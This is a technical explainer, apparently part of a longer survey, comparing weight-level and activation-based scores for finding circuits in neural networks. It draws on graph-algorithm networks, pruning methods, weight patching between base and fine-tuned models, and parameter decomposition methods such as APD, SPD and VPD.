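The plain weight gradient, zd, is the simplest score that responds to a particular task. It leaves out both the weight and the contrast between inputs, so we would expect it to rank edges less well than activation-based scores. He and colleagues compared it with the weight score, EAP and EAP-IG (with 20 steps) on two graph neural networks. On one network, it was the only score that failed to find the best circuit. On the other, it often did better than EAP and EAP-IG, while the weight score did worst.

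### A network with a known circuit

One of the networks imitates the Bellman-Ford algorithm, which finds the shortest distance from a source to every other place on a map. Each place stores the best distance found so far. The source starts at 0 and every other place starts at a large number, here 1,000. At each step, the algorithm updates the value d stored at every place v:

new d_v = minimum over neighbours u of (d_u + length of the road from u to v)

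If A is 3 from the source, and B is 2 from A and can be reached only through it, then B's value falls to 5 at the second step.

The network has two layers, one for each step. In each layer, a small MLP combines each neighbour's stored value with the length of the connecting road, and the layer takes the minimum over all neighbours. A second MLP computes the place's new stored value from that minimum and its current stored value. He and colleagues trained the network on a few graphs with at most 6 places and tested it on 300 graphs with up to 200 places. The training loss included an L1 penalty, equal to 0.001 times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which pushes weights that do little towards zero.

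Nerem and colleagues had already proved that a network trained in this way must learn Bellman-Ford, and had predicted that the smallest circuit would have 10 weights. In each layer, two weights bring the neighbour's value and the road's length into one neuron, and three more carry the sum through the rest of the two MLPs. Two layers therefore need 10 of the network's 18,240 weights.

He and colleagues corrupted inputs by setting the length of every road to 0 and swapping the starting values, so that the source began at 1,000 and every other place at 0. The gradient-based scores used the squared difference between the clean and corrupted outputs as the loss. For each high-scoring edge, the researchers added the best complete path through that edge to the selection. They then tested the network with only the selected weights.

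The weight score, EAP and EAP-IG all found the 10-edge circuit. Its test loss, based on relative errors in the distances, was 0.0545, slightly lower than the full network's 0.0578. Removing those 10 edges raised the full network's loss to about 21,871. The best circuit from the weight gradient needed 12 edges.

This is a small failure, since the weight gradient still led to a working circuit with less than 0.1% of the edges, and the comparison covers only one trained network. It matters mainly because the correct circuit was known in advance, so the two extra edges must be errors.

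### Where the two extra edges may come from

He and colleagues don't explain the failure, so this explanation is an inference from the formulas and the network's design. The weight gradient has several weaknesses that could cause the failure, but most don't apply to this network.

The best candidate explanation is that the score ignores the size of the weight. In this network each place counts as one of its own neighbours, so the minimum over neighbours already accounts for its own stored value. The second MLP also receives that value as a separate input, which the circuit doesn't need, so the L1 penalty should push the weight on that connection to zero.

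Now consider a place that is 3 from the source, during the first step. Its own stored value is 1,000 and the minimum over its neighbours is 3. Both feed the same neuron, so they share the same d. If we ignore differences in scale inside the network, the weight gradients are

- 1,000d for the edge from the stored value, which the circuit doesn't use
- 3d for the edge from the minimum, which it does.

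The unused edge scores more than 300 times as high as the needed edge. The needed edge never has the larger input of the two, because the minimum includes the place's own value. Each layer has one such unused edge, which would account for exactly two extra edges. That could be a coincidence, because a detour through one unneeded neuron would also add two edges, one in and one out.

The published formula for EAP complicates this explanation, because it also has no factor for the weight. Applied literally, it would have the same problem, because corruption changes the stored value from 1,000 to 0 and the minimum only from 3 to 0. But EAP found the 10-edge circuit, so either the calculation included the weight or the extra edges have another cause.

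#### Silent senders

If a sender is inactive on every clean input, all of its outgoing edges have a weight gradient of zero. This probably did not matter here, because every edge in the 10-edge circuit carries a distance or a road length, and these are positive almost everywhere.

It could have mattered in an earlier version of the experiment, where a place did not count as its own neighbour. The network then had to compare the best offer from the neighbours, a, with the place's own value, b, and did so with the identity

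min(a, b) = a − max(a − b, 0)

One neuron computed roughly a − b where this was positive, and output zero wherever the route through a neighbour was shorter. The weight gradient of its outgoing edge is zero at all of those places, but not at the source, whose own value of 0 is lower than that of any route through a neighbour. The score can therefore detect the edge only if the evaluated places include some where the neuron is active. He and colleagues used EAP-IG to find the circuit in this network, which had 17 edges.

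Multiplying the gradient by the weight still gives an edge a score of zero when its sender's activation is zero. Lee and colleagues used this score to prune the first layer of an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, computing the scores from images of one digit at a time. For images of 0, pruning kept connections from the digit's strokes and removed most of those from the background. They took this as clear evidence that their method removes unimportant connections. But if blank pixels have the value 0, all their connections score zero, including important ones such as those from the blank centre that distinguishes a 0 from an 8.

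#### Activations that never change

The weight gradient can also give a high score to an edge whose sender has the same activation on the clean and corrupted inputs. Few active neurons in the Bellman-Ford network are likely to stay constant, because the corruption changes every starting value and road length.

#### Cancellation

Opposite gradients on different examples or at different places can cancel, but that wouldn't easily explain why only the weight gradient failed here, because EAP also averages signed scores. The contributions to a circuit edge's gradient should also all have the same sign. On the corrupted input, a perfect Bellman-Ford network would output 0 everywhere, because all the roads have length 0 and every place either starts at 0 or has a neighbour that does. The clean outputs are positive distances, so raising an output increases the loss at every place except the source.

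#### Rescaled neurons

Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a factor and dividing its outgoing weights by the same factor changes the weight gradients, as shown earlier, but not the function the network computes.

The L1 penalty removes most of this freedom. Let A be the sum of the absolute incoming weights and B the sum of the absolute outgoing ones. Rescaling the neuron by a factor s changes their share of the penalty from A + B to

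sA + B/s

This is smallest when the two terms are equal, so training favours neurons whose incoming and outgoing weights have similar total absolute values. The comparison neuron in the earlier version had incoming weights of 0.59 and −0.61 and an outgoing weight of 0.96, so its totals were 1.20 and 0.96. An unlucky scale therefore probably didn't cause the extra edges.

The missing weight is the best explanation, and scoring edges by gradient times weight would test it. This score differs from the weight gradient only by the factor W, and it would be near zero for the unused edges. If it found the 10-edge circuit, the missing weight would be the cause. If it also needed 12 edges, the cause would have to be something the two scores share. He and colleagues did not include this score in their comparison.

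### When gradients average to zero

Cancellation is more serious when the metric is the network's training loss. Training adjusts the weights until no small change reduces the average loss. At that point, every weight has an average gradient of zero, even the weights the network depends on most.

LeCun, Denker and Solla dealt with this problem in 1990 in *Optimal Brain Damage*, an early method for removing weights from trained networks. They dropped the first-order term, since it is zero at a minimum, and used the second derivative h, which measures how sharply the loss curves as the weight changes. Ignoring interactions between weights, the estimated effect of removing a weight W is

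rise in loss ≈ ½hW²

Suppose a network has one weight, W = 2, and outputs W times its input. Its two training examples both have an input of 1, but their targets are 1 and 3. The loss is the squared error, so an output of 2 is the best compromise.

| | Target 1 | Target 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with W = 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight gradient | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Gradient-times-weight | +4 | −4 | 0 |
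| Loss with the weight removed | 1 | 9 | 5 |

Removing the weight raises the average loss by 4, but the gradient averages zero, whether or not it is multiplied by the weight. The second derivative is 2, so the second-order term is ½ × 2 × 2² = 4, which matches the increase exactly because the loss is quadratic. Summing the absolute values of the gradient scores, as Hamblin and colleagues do over images, also avoids a score of zero.

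The effectiveness score that Turner and colleagues used on virtual weights has the same form as the *Optimal Brain Damage* estimate.

The problem doesn't affect every circuit search. The loss in the Bellman-Ford experiment compares the clean output with the corrupted one, and training did not minimise that difference. Similarly, training a language model doesn't minimise or maximise the logit difference between "Mary" and "John", so the average gradient of that difference needn't be zero.

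### What multiplying by the weight repairs

The table shows which weaknesses remain in other scores. For EAP and EAP-IG, it assumes the full formula, including the weight.

| Weakness | Weight gradient | Gradient-times-weight | EAP | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the size of the weight | Yes | No | No | No |
| Changes when a neuron is rescaled | Yes | No | No | No |
| Gives zero if the sender is silent on the clean input | Yes | Yes | Only if it is also silent on the corrupted input | Only if it is also silent on the corrupted input |
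| Credits a sender whose activation never changes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Gives zero if the receiver is silent on the clean input | Yes | Yes | Yes | Less often |
| Lets signed scores cancel in an average | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Multiplying by the weight fixes the first two weaknesses, and comparing two inputs fixes the next two. EAP as printed, without the weight, would still have the first two. The slope at the clean input is also flat when the receiver is inactive, which EAP-IG partly corrects.

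#### Conserved totals and empty layers

Gradient-times-weight has another problem if we rank all the edges in a network together. *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka et al., 2020) proved that the scores of the edges entering a hidden neuron have the same sum as the scores of the edges leaving it.

The proof is short when a neuron sets negative inputs to zero. Let s be the neuron's input, a its activation, and g the derivative of the metric with respect to a.

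1. Each incoming edge has the score Wzd. All of them share the same d, and the values Wz add up to s once we include the neuron's constant, so the incoming total is sd.
2. If s is positive, then a = s and d = g. If s is negative, a and d are both zero. Either way, sd = ag.
3. Each outgoing edge has the score W_k a d_k, where W_k is its weight and d_k is the derivative at its receiver. By the chain rule, g is the sum of all the W_k d_k, so the outgoing total is also ag.

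In a simple layered network without constants, every layer has the same total score. If one layer has 100 weights and another has 10,000, the average score in the larger layer is 100 times lower. A single cutoff for the whole network removes mostly edges from the larger layer, and at high levels of pruning it can remove all of them, so no signal can get through. Tanaka and colleagues call this layer-collapse.

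They observed it in image classifiers pruned before training. Lee and colleagues' method, which ranks weights by the absolute value of gradient times weight, removed the layer with the most weights first. Scoring by weight emptied the widest layers first, and random pruning emptied the smallest. The law holds exactly for signed scores, but the absolute scores closely followed the same pattern.

The remedy for layer-collapse is to prune in many small rounds and recompute the scores each time. As a layer shrinks, its total score is divided among fewer edges, so their average score rises and they become less likely to be pruned. Tanaka and colleagues proved that this prevents layer-collapse if all the scores are positive. Their method, SynFlow, makes them positive by using the absolute values of the weights and feeding the network an input of all ones. SynFlow uses no data, so like the weight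 score it ranks edges the same way for every task and can't pick out the circuit for one behaviour.

The same law partly applies to activation-based scores. If we replace z with z′ − z, the incoming total becomes (s′ − s)d and the outgoing total becomes (a′ − a)g. These are equal when the neuron is active on both inputs or inactive on both. EAP therefore also tends to give lower scores to edges in large layers.

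A conserved total does no harm when the behaviour depends on only a few edges in each layer. In most layers of the Bellman-Ford circuit, only one edge contributes, so it receives the layer's whole total however many other edges the layer contains. The risk of missing edges is greatest when many edges in a large layer each contribute a little. Selecting complete paths, as He and colleagues do, also ensures that the signal has at least one route through the network.

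Rescoring has not shown a clear benefit for circuits. Hamblin and colleagues tested FORCE, an iterative form of gradient-times-weight scoring, on circuits for single filters in image networks, and it performed about as well as scoring once.

#### Does the score choose edges or only layers?

A scoring method can look successful because it keeps a sensible proportion of each layer, even if its choice of individual edges is no better than random. *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization* tests for this by shuffling which weights survive within each layer while keeping their number the same. If performance doesn't change, the score was useful only for setting how many weights to keep in each layer.

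The researchers applied the test to image classifiers that they pruned before training. Shuffling left accuracy unchanged or improved it for every method they tested, including gradient-times-weight, SynFlow and the weight score. Drawing new starting values for the surviving weights didn't reduce accuracy either, so the individual connections selected by these scores did not matter.

This is weaker evidence against using gradient-times-weight to find circuits than it may appear. An untrained network has random weights, so there is no learned circuit to find. Training after pruning can also make up for poor choices, whereas a circuit has to work with the weights as they are. When applied after some training, both gradient-times-weight and the weight score gave higher accuracy, and shuffling did reduce it. On a ResNet-18, pruning by weight after training removed 96.5% of the weights without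 losing accuracy, compared with 89.3% for gradient-times-weight before training and only 20% for random pruning.

Shuffling would also be a useful control for circuits, especially when comparing weight gradients with EAP. If a shuffled circuit with the same number of edges in each layer were equally faithful, the score would be useful only for choosing how many edges to keep in each layer.

### Seven algorithms in one network

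The other network that He and colleagues studied performs seven graph algorithms, and the part they searched for circuits has 99,712 edges. Three of the tasks depend on road lengths: Bellman-Ford, Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm and Prim's algorithm, which finds the set of roads with the smallest total length that connects every place. Two others are breadth-first and depth-first search, which explore the graph. The last two look for places or roads whose removal would split the graph.

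Each task has its own small components for encoding the input and decoding the answer, but all tasks share a two-layer core, which the network applies repeatedly. He and colleagues trained the network on graphs with 4 to 16 places. On graphs with 80 places, its accuracy ranged from 98% for breadth-first search to 36% for depth-first search. The network is also less sparse than the Bellman-Ford one. Its L1 penalty started at zero and grew during training.

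To corrupt an input, they set all its features to zero but left the roads in place. Depending on the task, these features included the places' position labels, the marker for the source and the road lengths. The loss for the gradient-based scores was the difference between the network's answers on clean and corrupted inputs, plus a smaller term for the difference between its internal values.

Nobody knows the right circuit for any of the seven tasks, so the test had to use the network's behaviour. Let n be the share of predictions that change when we remove the circuit, and s the share that stay the same when we run the circuit alone. A high n means that the circuit is necessary, and a high s means that it is sufficient. The combined measure, called the characterization score, is their harmonic mean:

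characterization score = 2ns / (n + s)

The harmonic mean is low if either number is low. A circuit with n = 1 and s = 0.1 gets 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.55. The formulas printed in the paper count unchanged predictions where this description counts changed ones, and vice versa. They would give high scores to circuits that do nothing, and they conflict with the paper's guidance on how to read the results. Both shares compare the circuit with the full network, not the correct answers, so a circuit for depth-first search can score well by reproducing the network's mistakes.

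He et al. built circuits from the 10 to 3,000 highest-scoring edges, adding complete paths as before. On most tasks, the weight gradient, EAP and EAP-IG all consistently beat the weight score. The weight gradient often beat EAP and EAP-IG too, which He et al. call surprising. They published these results as curves for one trained network, so it is hard to tell how large or reliable this advantage is.

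The circuits also seem to reflect what the tasks have in common. The circuits for the three algorithms that use road lengths overlapped strongly, and so did those for depth-first search and the two tasks about splitting the graph. EAP and EAP-IG showed the overlap within the road-length group more clearly, but the weight gradient showed the other group's overlap at smaller circuit sizes than they did. So the weight gradient finds task-specific edges, even though it doesn't use the weights themselves. The weight score can't do this, because it gives the same circuit for all seven tasks.

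#### Why might the weight gradient beat EAP?

Leaving out the weight should not by itself improve a score, so the weight gradient's advantage probably comes from something else, possibly the way circuits are tested. He and colleagues run a circuit alone by keeping only its weights, which amounts to zeroing every other edge. EAP instead estimates the effect of patching, so it gives a score of zero to any edge that delivers the same value on both inputs, as edge A does in the earlier example. The weight gradient can rank such an edge highly, which is an advantage when the test zeroes everything outside the circuit.

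The corruption keeps this mismatch smaller than it might be. It sets all the features to zero, so the network's activations depend only on its constants and on the roads. If the constants were also zero, every z′ would be zero and EAP would equal gradient-times-weight with the sign reversed. So the explanation depends on how much of the network's activity comes from constants, which the paper doesn't report.

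What the comparison shows also depends on how EAP was computed. If EAP left out the weight, as the printed formula does, it would differ from the weight gradient only in using z′ − z instead of z, so the comparison would not show whether including the weight helps. Comparing with EAP-IG would not show this either if it also left out the weight. Computing the scores with the full formula and testing the circuits by patching as well as zeroing would show how much of the weight gradient's advantage comes from the choice of test.

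### Why the weight score and the weight gradient trade places

Gradient-times-weight is the product of W and zd, so on a logarithmic scale the two factors add up:

log |Wzd| = log |W| + log |zd|

The factor that varies more from edge to edge influences the ranking more. In a sparse network, a few weights are large and thousands are close to zero, so W can largely determine the ranking. If most weights have similar sizes but many neurons are active only on particular tasks, zd should matter more. This could explain why the weight score succeeded on the Bellman-Ford network and the weight gradient did well on the denser one.

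The L1 penalty strengthens the case for the weight score. At a minimum of the training loss plus 0.001 times the sum of the absolute weights, the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel for every nonzero weight. The gradient of the training loss therefore has size 0.001 for all these weights, and gradient-times-weight has size 0.001 × |W|. So on the task the network was trained on, ranking by gradient-times-weight gives the same order as ranking by weight, while the plain gradient can't be used to rank these weights. This applies only roughly to the Bellman-Ford experiment, because He and colleagues used a different loss for the scores and also shrank the weights in another way during training.

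They also tracked how the circuit changed during training. After 1,000 passes through the training data, the network already performed well on the test graphs, but its circuit had 73 edges. The circuit shrank to 31 edges after 2,000 passes and 10 after 3,000. As training continued, the L1 penalty removed connections that the earlier version had used, until little remained except the smallest circuit, which is easy to find by looking for large weights.

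#### Sparsity or the number of tasks?

The Bellman-Ford network is sparser than the seven-task network, and it performs only one task, so all of its useful weights belong to the circuit we are looking for. In the seven-task network, a large weight may serve a different task, even if the network is very sparse. Either difference could explain the results, and the experiments don't separate them.

Hamblin and colleagues provide some evidence that the number of jobs a network does matters. They trained an image classifier with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero, then looked for circuits that reproduce the activations of single filters. Gradient-times-weight still beat the weight score. A classifier has to recognise many kinds of object, so many of its large weights have little to do with any one filter. A connection with a large weight can also reach the filter only through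 a later connection with a tiny weight. Its weight score is still high, but its gradient is small because it passes back through that later connection. These results show a limit of the weight score, but Hamblin and colleagues did not test whether the plain weight gradient would be enough.

He and colleagues trained another sparse network on two tasks at once, finding shortest distances and deciding which places are reachable from the source. This did not separate the effect of sparsity from that of the number of tasks, because the two tasks shared almost everything. The network decided whether a place was reachable by multiplying its internal distance by −0.29 and adding 2.65. EAP-IG found a circuit of 11 edges out of 18,432, almost identical to the one for distances alone. A weight score could do well on a network like this because the large weights serve both tasks.

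#### Experiments that would separate the explanations

A direct test would vary the strength of the L1 penalty and the number of tasks independently, in otherwise identical networks, and train each network from several random starting points. The tasks would need to use different parts of the network, so that one shortcut couldn't solve them all. If sparsity matters, the weight score should get worse as the penalty weakens, even in networks with one task. If the number of tasks matters, the score should get worse as we add tasks, even in networks that are equally sparse.

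The comparison should include gradient-times-weight and EAP with the weight in its formula. Comparing gradient-times-weight with the weight gradient would show how much including the weight helps, and comparing it with EAP would show how much contrasting inputs helps. Every circuit would need to be selected by the same procedure and tested with both zeroing and patching.

Some checks need no new training. Measuring how widely |W| and |zd| vary in the two existing networks would show whether the more variable factor also gives the better circuits. The Bellman-Ford network was saved after 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 passes, so the scores can be compared as the network becomes sparser while the task stays the same. A third check is to rescale each hidden neuron in the final version by a random amount, leaving the network's function unchanged, and recompute the scores. The circuits from gradient-times-weight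 and the full EAP formula should stay the same, but those from the weight score and the weight gradient may change.

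## Can weight-level scores be improved?

Gradient-times-weight still doesn't account for the contrast between inputs, and it depends on the gradient at a single point. It could be improved by adding the contrast and averaging the gradient over several points, as EAP-IG does for activations. Another option is to compare two models instead of two inputs. A more radical approach is to learn larger units and score those instead of single weights.

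### Averaging the slope for a single weight

Sheng and Fu adapted EAP-IG to individual weights and call the result path-integrated weight attribution. In the notation used earlier, the score is

score = W(z − z′) × (average of d over 20 points between the two inputs)

They sum this over token positions and average it over 64 pairs of inputs. The metric is the loss on the clean input's correct answer, so a negative score means the connection helps the model.

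Suppose W = 2, z = 3 and z′ = 0, and the slope d is 0 at the clean input but averages −0.4 along the path. Gradient-times-weight gives 2 × 3 × 0 = 0, so it misses the connection. The path-integrated score is 2 × 3 × (−0.4) = −2.4.

Sheng and Fu's path differs slightly from EAP-IG's because they blend the activation that enters each scored matrix as well as the input embeddings, so the blending compounds. In a simple chain of linear layers, when the embeddings are halfway from corrupted to clean, the first scored activation is only a quarter of the way and the next an eighth. Many of the slopes for later layers therefore probably come from points near the corrupted input, yet each slope counts equally and is multiplied by the full difference z − z′. Sheng and Fu do not assume that their scores add up to the total change in the metric, as the scores in ordinary integrated gradients do.

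Zeroing the 10,000 highest-ranked weights (about one in 40,000 of those scored) raised the loss more than zeroing random weights in 16 of 18 cases, but the size of the increase varied widely. In a model with three quarters of its weights fixed at zero, the loss rose by between 0.04 and 1.22 on eight of the nine tasks. (A rise of 1.2 cuts the probability of the correct token to about 30% of its previous value.) In the dense model, the loss rose by 0.45 or more on three tasks but by less than 0.01 on five others. Zeroing random weights never changed the loss by more than 0.0006.

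The two exceptions were on the same task, one in each model, which suggests that the task caused them rather than chance. Sheng and Fu's explanation is that the ranking mixes helpful and harmful weights. Zeroing the two groups separately would test this.

Outperforming random weights is also easy. The check doesn't compare the score with gradient-times-weight, which needs no corrupted input and only one gradient computation per example. The check therefore shows that the score finds weights that matter, but not that the contrast or the averaging helped.

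### Moving weights between two models

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, keep the input fixed and change the model. They start with a base model and a version of it fine-tuned (trained further) to follow instructions. They copy one component's weights from the tuned model into the base model and measure how much of the gap between the two this closes:

effect = [m(base with copied weights) − m(base)] / [m(tuned) − m(base)]

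An effect of 0 means the copied weights made no difference, and 1 means they closed the whole gap. A component is either an attention head, represented by its query and output weights, or a single MLP neuron with its incoming and outgoing weights.

The metric m must be chosen carefully because an instruction such as "answer in capital letters" affects a whole reply, not just one token. Sun and colleagues took the tuned model's residual stream on prompts with the instruction, subtracted the stream on the same prompts without it, and averaged the differences. The average is a direction that represents the instruction, and m is the similarity between a model's residual stream and that direction. Adding the direction to the base model's stream made the model follow the instruction more often, so the direction reflects more than the prompt's wording. But the procedure gave reliable directions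 for only six of the tasks in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check.

A large model has too many neurons to patch one by one, so Sun and colleagues also use a first-order estimate:

effect ≈ [sum of (W_tuned − W_base) × ∂m/∂W] / [m(tuned) − m(base)]

The sum covers all the component's weights, and the derivatives come from the base model. Each term multiplies the weight gradient by a change in the weight, as in the zeroing estimate, but the change is the one fine-tuning made instead of −W.

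The table compares the estimate with exact patching for each of three Llama models, averaged over the six tasks. The times are for scoring neurons.

| Model size (parameters) | Top 20 heads in common | Top 1,000 neurons in common | Time for exact patching | Time for estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 66% | 80% | 25 hours | 6 seconds |
| 8 billion | 68% | 53% | 5.6 days | 5 seconds |
| 13 billion | 66% | 49% | 20 days | 28 seconds |

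The agreement is far better than chance, but at 13 billion parameters the estimate misses half of the most important neurons. Sun and colleagues treat it as a way to screen candidates before exact patching, which can't recover the neurons the estimate missed.

### Where training wrote a signal and where the signal gathers

The argument for weight patching is that activation patching can't distinguish a component that produces a signal from one that collects it. Sun and colleagues ran both methods on the same prompts. Weight patching copies a component's weights from the tuned model, while activation patching copies its output, which depends on the component's own weights and on everything that changed earlier in the network.

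In this simplified example, each component multiplies one input by one weight, and the metric is the output. Arrows run from the base model to the tuned one.

| Component | Weight | Input | Output | Effect of activation patching | Effect of weight patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 → 4 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 8 | +6 | +6 |
| Q | 2 → 2 | 1 → 4 | 2 → 8 | +6 | 0 |
| R | 1 → 2 | 0 → 4 | 0 → 8 | +8 | 0 |

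Activation patching gives P and Q the same score, although fine-tuning changed only P. Q's output rose because its input did, and weight patching correctly gives Q a score of zero.

On the capital-letters task, activation patching pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, and weight patching to neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of those heads badly damaged the behaviour, but restoring them alone recovered much less of it than restoring the early neurons did. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons store what the model learned in fine-tuning, and that the heads collect this information and pass it on.

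Component R shows why patching one component at a time might favour early neurons. Fine-tuning doubled R's weight, but R receives no input in the base model, so copying only that weight into the base model has no effect. The method therefore undervalues any component that fine-tuning adapted to work with other changes. This affects late components most, because more of the network before them has changed. Part of the shift towards early layers could therefore come from the method rather than the model. The early neurons also seem to work as a group, since disabling a modest number of them caused a sudden collapse that no single neuron could explain.

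Sun and colleagues also estimate which earlier components supply a given head. Let g be the gradient of the metric at the head's input. The score for a supplier is

link = sum over the supplier's weights of (W_tuned − W_base) × ∂(head's input · g)/∂W

This resembles EAP, but it counts only the change due to the sender's own weights. It also includes effects that reach the head through other components, so it doesn't isolate a single edge. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the suppliers of the top 20 heads from activation patching overlapped with the neurons from weight patching by 35% on average, and by 54% for the best-matching head. This supports the proposed division of labour, but some overlap is expected because both rankings multiply the same weight changes by a gradient.

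In another test, they copied the weights of the top 5% of heads and neurons into the base model. Components chosen by weight patching restored more of the behaviour than those chosen by activation patching. But this test also matches one of the scores, because weight patching is designed to find weights worth copying. Merging models with different skills gives better evidence that the scores are useful. Sun and colleagues weighted each model's changes to a component by that component's score, and the merged models had the best average results in three of four combinations.

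### Splitting the weights into learned components

Both methods still score units that the architecture supplies, such as a weight, a neuron or a head. If a computation is spread across many of these, each gets a small part of the credit. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed learning the units instead. Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each of which can have an entry for every weight in the network. The training pushes the components to

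- add up to the original weights
- reproduce the output on any one input with only a few of them active
- be simple, meaning that each uses few layers and reads from and writes to few directions.

The paper calls the first property faithfulness, but this property is stricter than circuit faithfulness because networks with different weights can behave the same way.

To decide which components an input uses, APD multiplies each entry of a component P by the gradient for the same weight and adds up the results:

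score of P = sum over all weights of P_w × ∂(output)/∂W_w

This score is gradient-times-weight for a whole component instead of a single connection. It takes one backward pass per output. The method keeps the k components with the highest scores, runs the network with only those, and adjusts them to bring the output closer to the original network's.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks where they had a good idea of the right answer. One was the earlier network that passes five features through two dimensions. Its weight matrix has one column per feature, and an input with only one active feature uses only that column. The right decomposition therefore has five components, one for each column. Standard factorisations such as singular value decomposition can't find it, because they give at most two components for a matrix with two rows. APD found all five components, which pointed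 in almost the same directions as the true columns (cosine similarity 0.998) but were about 11% too short.

### Why random ablation replaced gradients

APD needed a lot of tuning even on these toy networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, give several reasons:

- Each component takes as much memory as the whole network.
- The researcher has to choose k, the number of active components, without knowing the right value.
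- Components outside the top k receive no training signal on that input, so mistakes are hard to correct.
- Gradient scores are only first-order estimates, and often poor ones.

The last problem is worse in APD than in a circuit search, where a bad score misranks an edge. APD uses the scores to determine which components learn to handle which inputs, so a consistent error changes the components themselves.

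Their replacement, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), splits each weight matrix into pieces called subcomponents. Each is the outer product of two vectors, so it reads from one direction and writes to one direction. For each input, a small trained network assigns every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number

mask = g + (1 − g)r

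where r is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If g = 1, the subcomponent stays intact. If g = 0.95, the method may remove up to 5% of it, and if g = 0, any amount. Training makes the masked network match the original while a penalty pushes every g towards zero. A subcomponent can keep a high importance only if removing it would change the output.

The method ablates many subcomponents at once, so it can detect interactions that single-edge scores miss. Suppose either of two subcomponents is enough to produce the answer. If both had g = 0, some masks would remove both and change the output, so at least one must count as important. If the answer requires both subcomponents, both must count as important. EAP-IG gave edges the same scores in these two situations.

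Two subcomponents that cancel each other must also both count as important, because a random mask will usually remove more of one than of the other. But the usual goal is to find the smallest faithful circuit, which would leave both out.

### What the toy networks show

The table gives the average length of the learned pieces divided by the length of the true ones, so 1 is perfect. In the "identity" versions, an extra layer in the middle passes its input through unchanged.

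| Toy network | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 5 features in 2 dimensions, identity | Failed to find the right components | 0.992 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions, identity | Failed to find the right components | 1.031 |

APD had struggled on networks with more than two MLP layers. SPD also worked on a network with three, although its results varied with the random starting point.

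This is good evidence that SPD is the better method, but weaker evidence against gradients, because SPD changed several things at once. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute the improvement in length to dropping APD's simplicity penalty, which had shrunk the components. In the online discussion *Attribution-based parameter decomposition*, APD's developers said they had earlier scored components by ablating them one at a time and noticed little difference from gradients. They had tried this mostly on one hand-built network and still expected gradients to fail in larger models, mainly because of saturated attention.

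The right answer can also be uncertain, even in a toy model. In one example, a network with 50 neurons had to compute 100 simple functions. APD and SPD both split the weights entering the neurons into 100 pieces, one per function. APD did the same with the outgoing weights, but SPD split them into 50 pieces that were always active together and so formed a single component. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD is right and that APD used a bad value of k, but they had not been sure beforehand which answer to expect.

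A reader commenting on *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* raised a more basic objection. The reader argued that because each weight matrix is a linear map and the pieces have to add up to it, the method can only recover a set of independent directions or return the whole map. The toy results fit this description, since the five columns belong to five separate inputs and the method returned the identity layer and the outgoing weights whole. This limits what the method can separate within one matrix, but finding which independent directions a network uses together would still be informative.

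### From toy networks to a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) introduces the latest version, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). Random masks rarely produce the most damaging combination of cuts, so VPD also uses gradients to search for the masks that most change the output, then trains the subcomponents to withstand them. Gradients are less risky here because VPD runs the network with the chosen masks and measures how much the output actually changes.

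Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 subcomponents remained in use, and on average 205 of them were important at each token position. The table shows the loss with different subcomponents removed.

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Less important subcomponents randomly ablated | 2.84 |
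| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 |

Keeping about 2% of the subcomponents at each position therefore preserves much of the model's performance. But the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12% of its training, so the lost performance is not trivial.

The decomposition also withstands only a limited search for damaging masks. The KL divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, by which point the output had little in common with the original. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that VPD only partly meets the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete resistance might not be desirable, but they agree that the model is "not at all robust"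 to 160 steps.

VPD reconstructed the model's MLP layers better than transcoders with the same number of active units. This advantage disappeared when both methods were trained on the same objectives, although VPD still did better on objectives it hadn't been trained on. It also divided attention layers into interpretable parts that usually span several heads, which a graph with one node per head can't represent. The post announcing the work, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describes the approach as more or less ready for larger models. One commenter was less sure that VPD could separate two circuits that are both active nearly all the time.

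The subcomponents are nodes, so a circuit still needs edges between them. Bushnaq and colleagues compute those edges with gradient attributions, so learned importances replace gradients only in choosing the subcomponents.

### Questions that need a weight-level answer

In a graph of single neurons, path-integrated weight attribution and EAP-IG with the weight included both estimate what happens when a connection carries its corrupted value. The weight-level version is more useful inside a transformer, where an activation-based score can show that an edge between two heads matters, but not which of the edge's many weights are responsible.

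Weight patching uses the logic of activation patching to find which weights fine-tuning changed to produce a behaviour, which activations alone can't show. Components P and Q have identical outputs in both models, so only their weights show which of them fine-tuning changed. The result always depends on which two models are compared. If the base model already has the ability, fine-tuning may leave the relevant weights unchanged, and weight patching will then give them a score of zero even if the behaviour depends on them.

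Parameter decomposition needs only one model. Like activation-based scoring, it uses ablation and scores importance separately for each input, but its subcomponents are fixed parts of the weights. A researcher can therefore change one directly and predict the effect on other inputs. Bushnaq and colleagues used their subcomponents to manually edit how the language model predicts words for emotions. An activation-based circuit can show where to look for such an edit, but it doesn't specify the new weights.

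## How do scores become a small circuit, and when does a learned mask do better?

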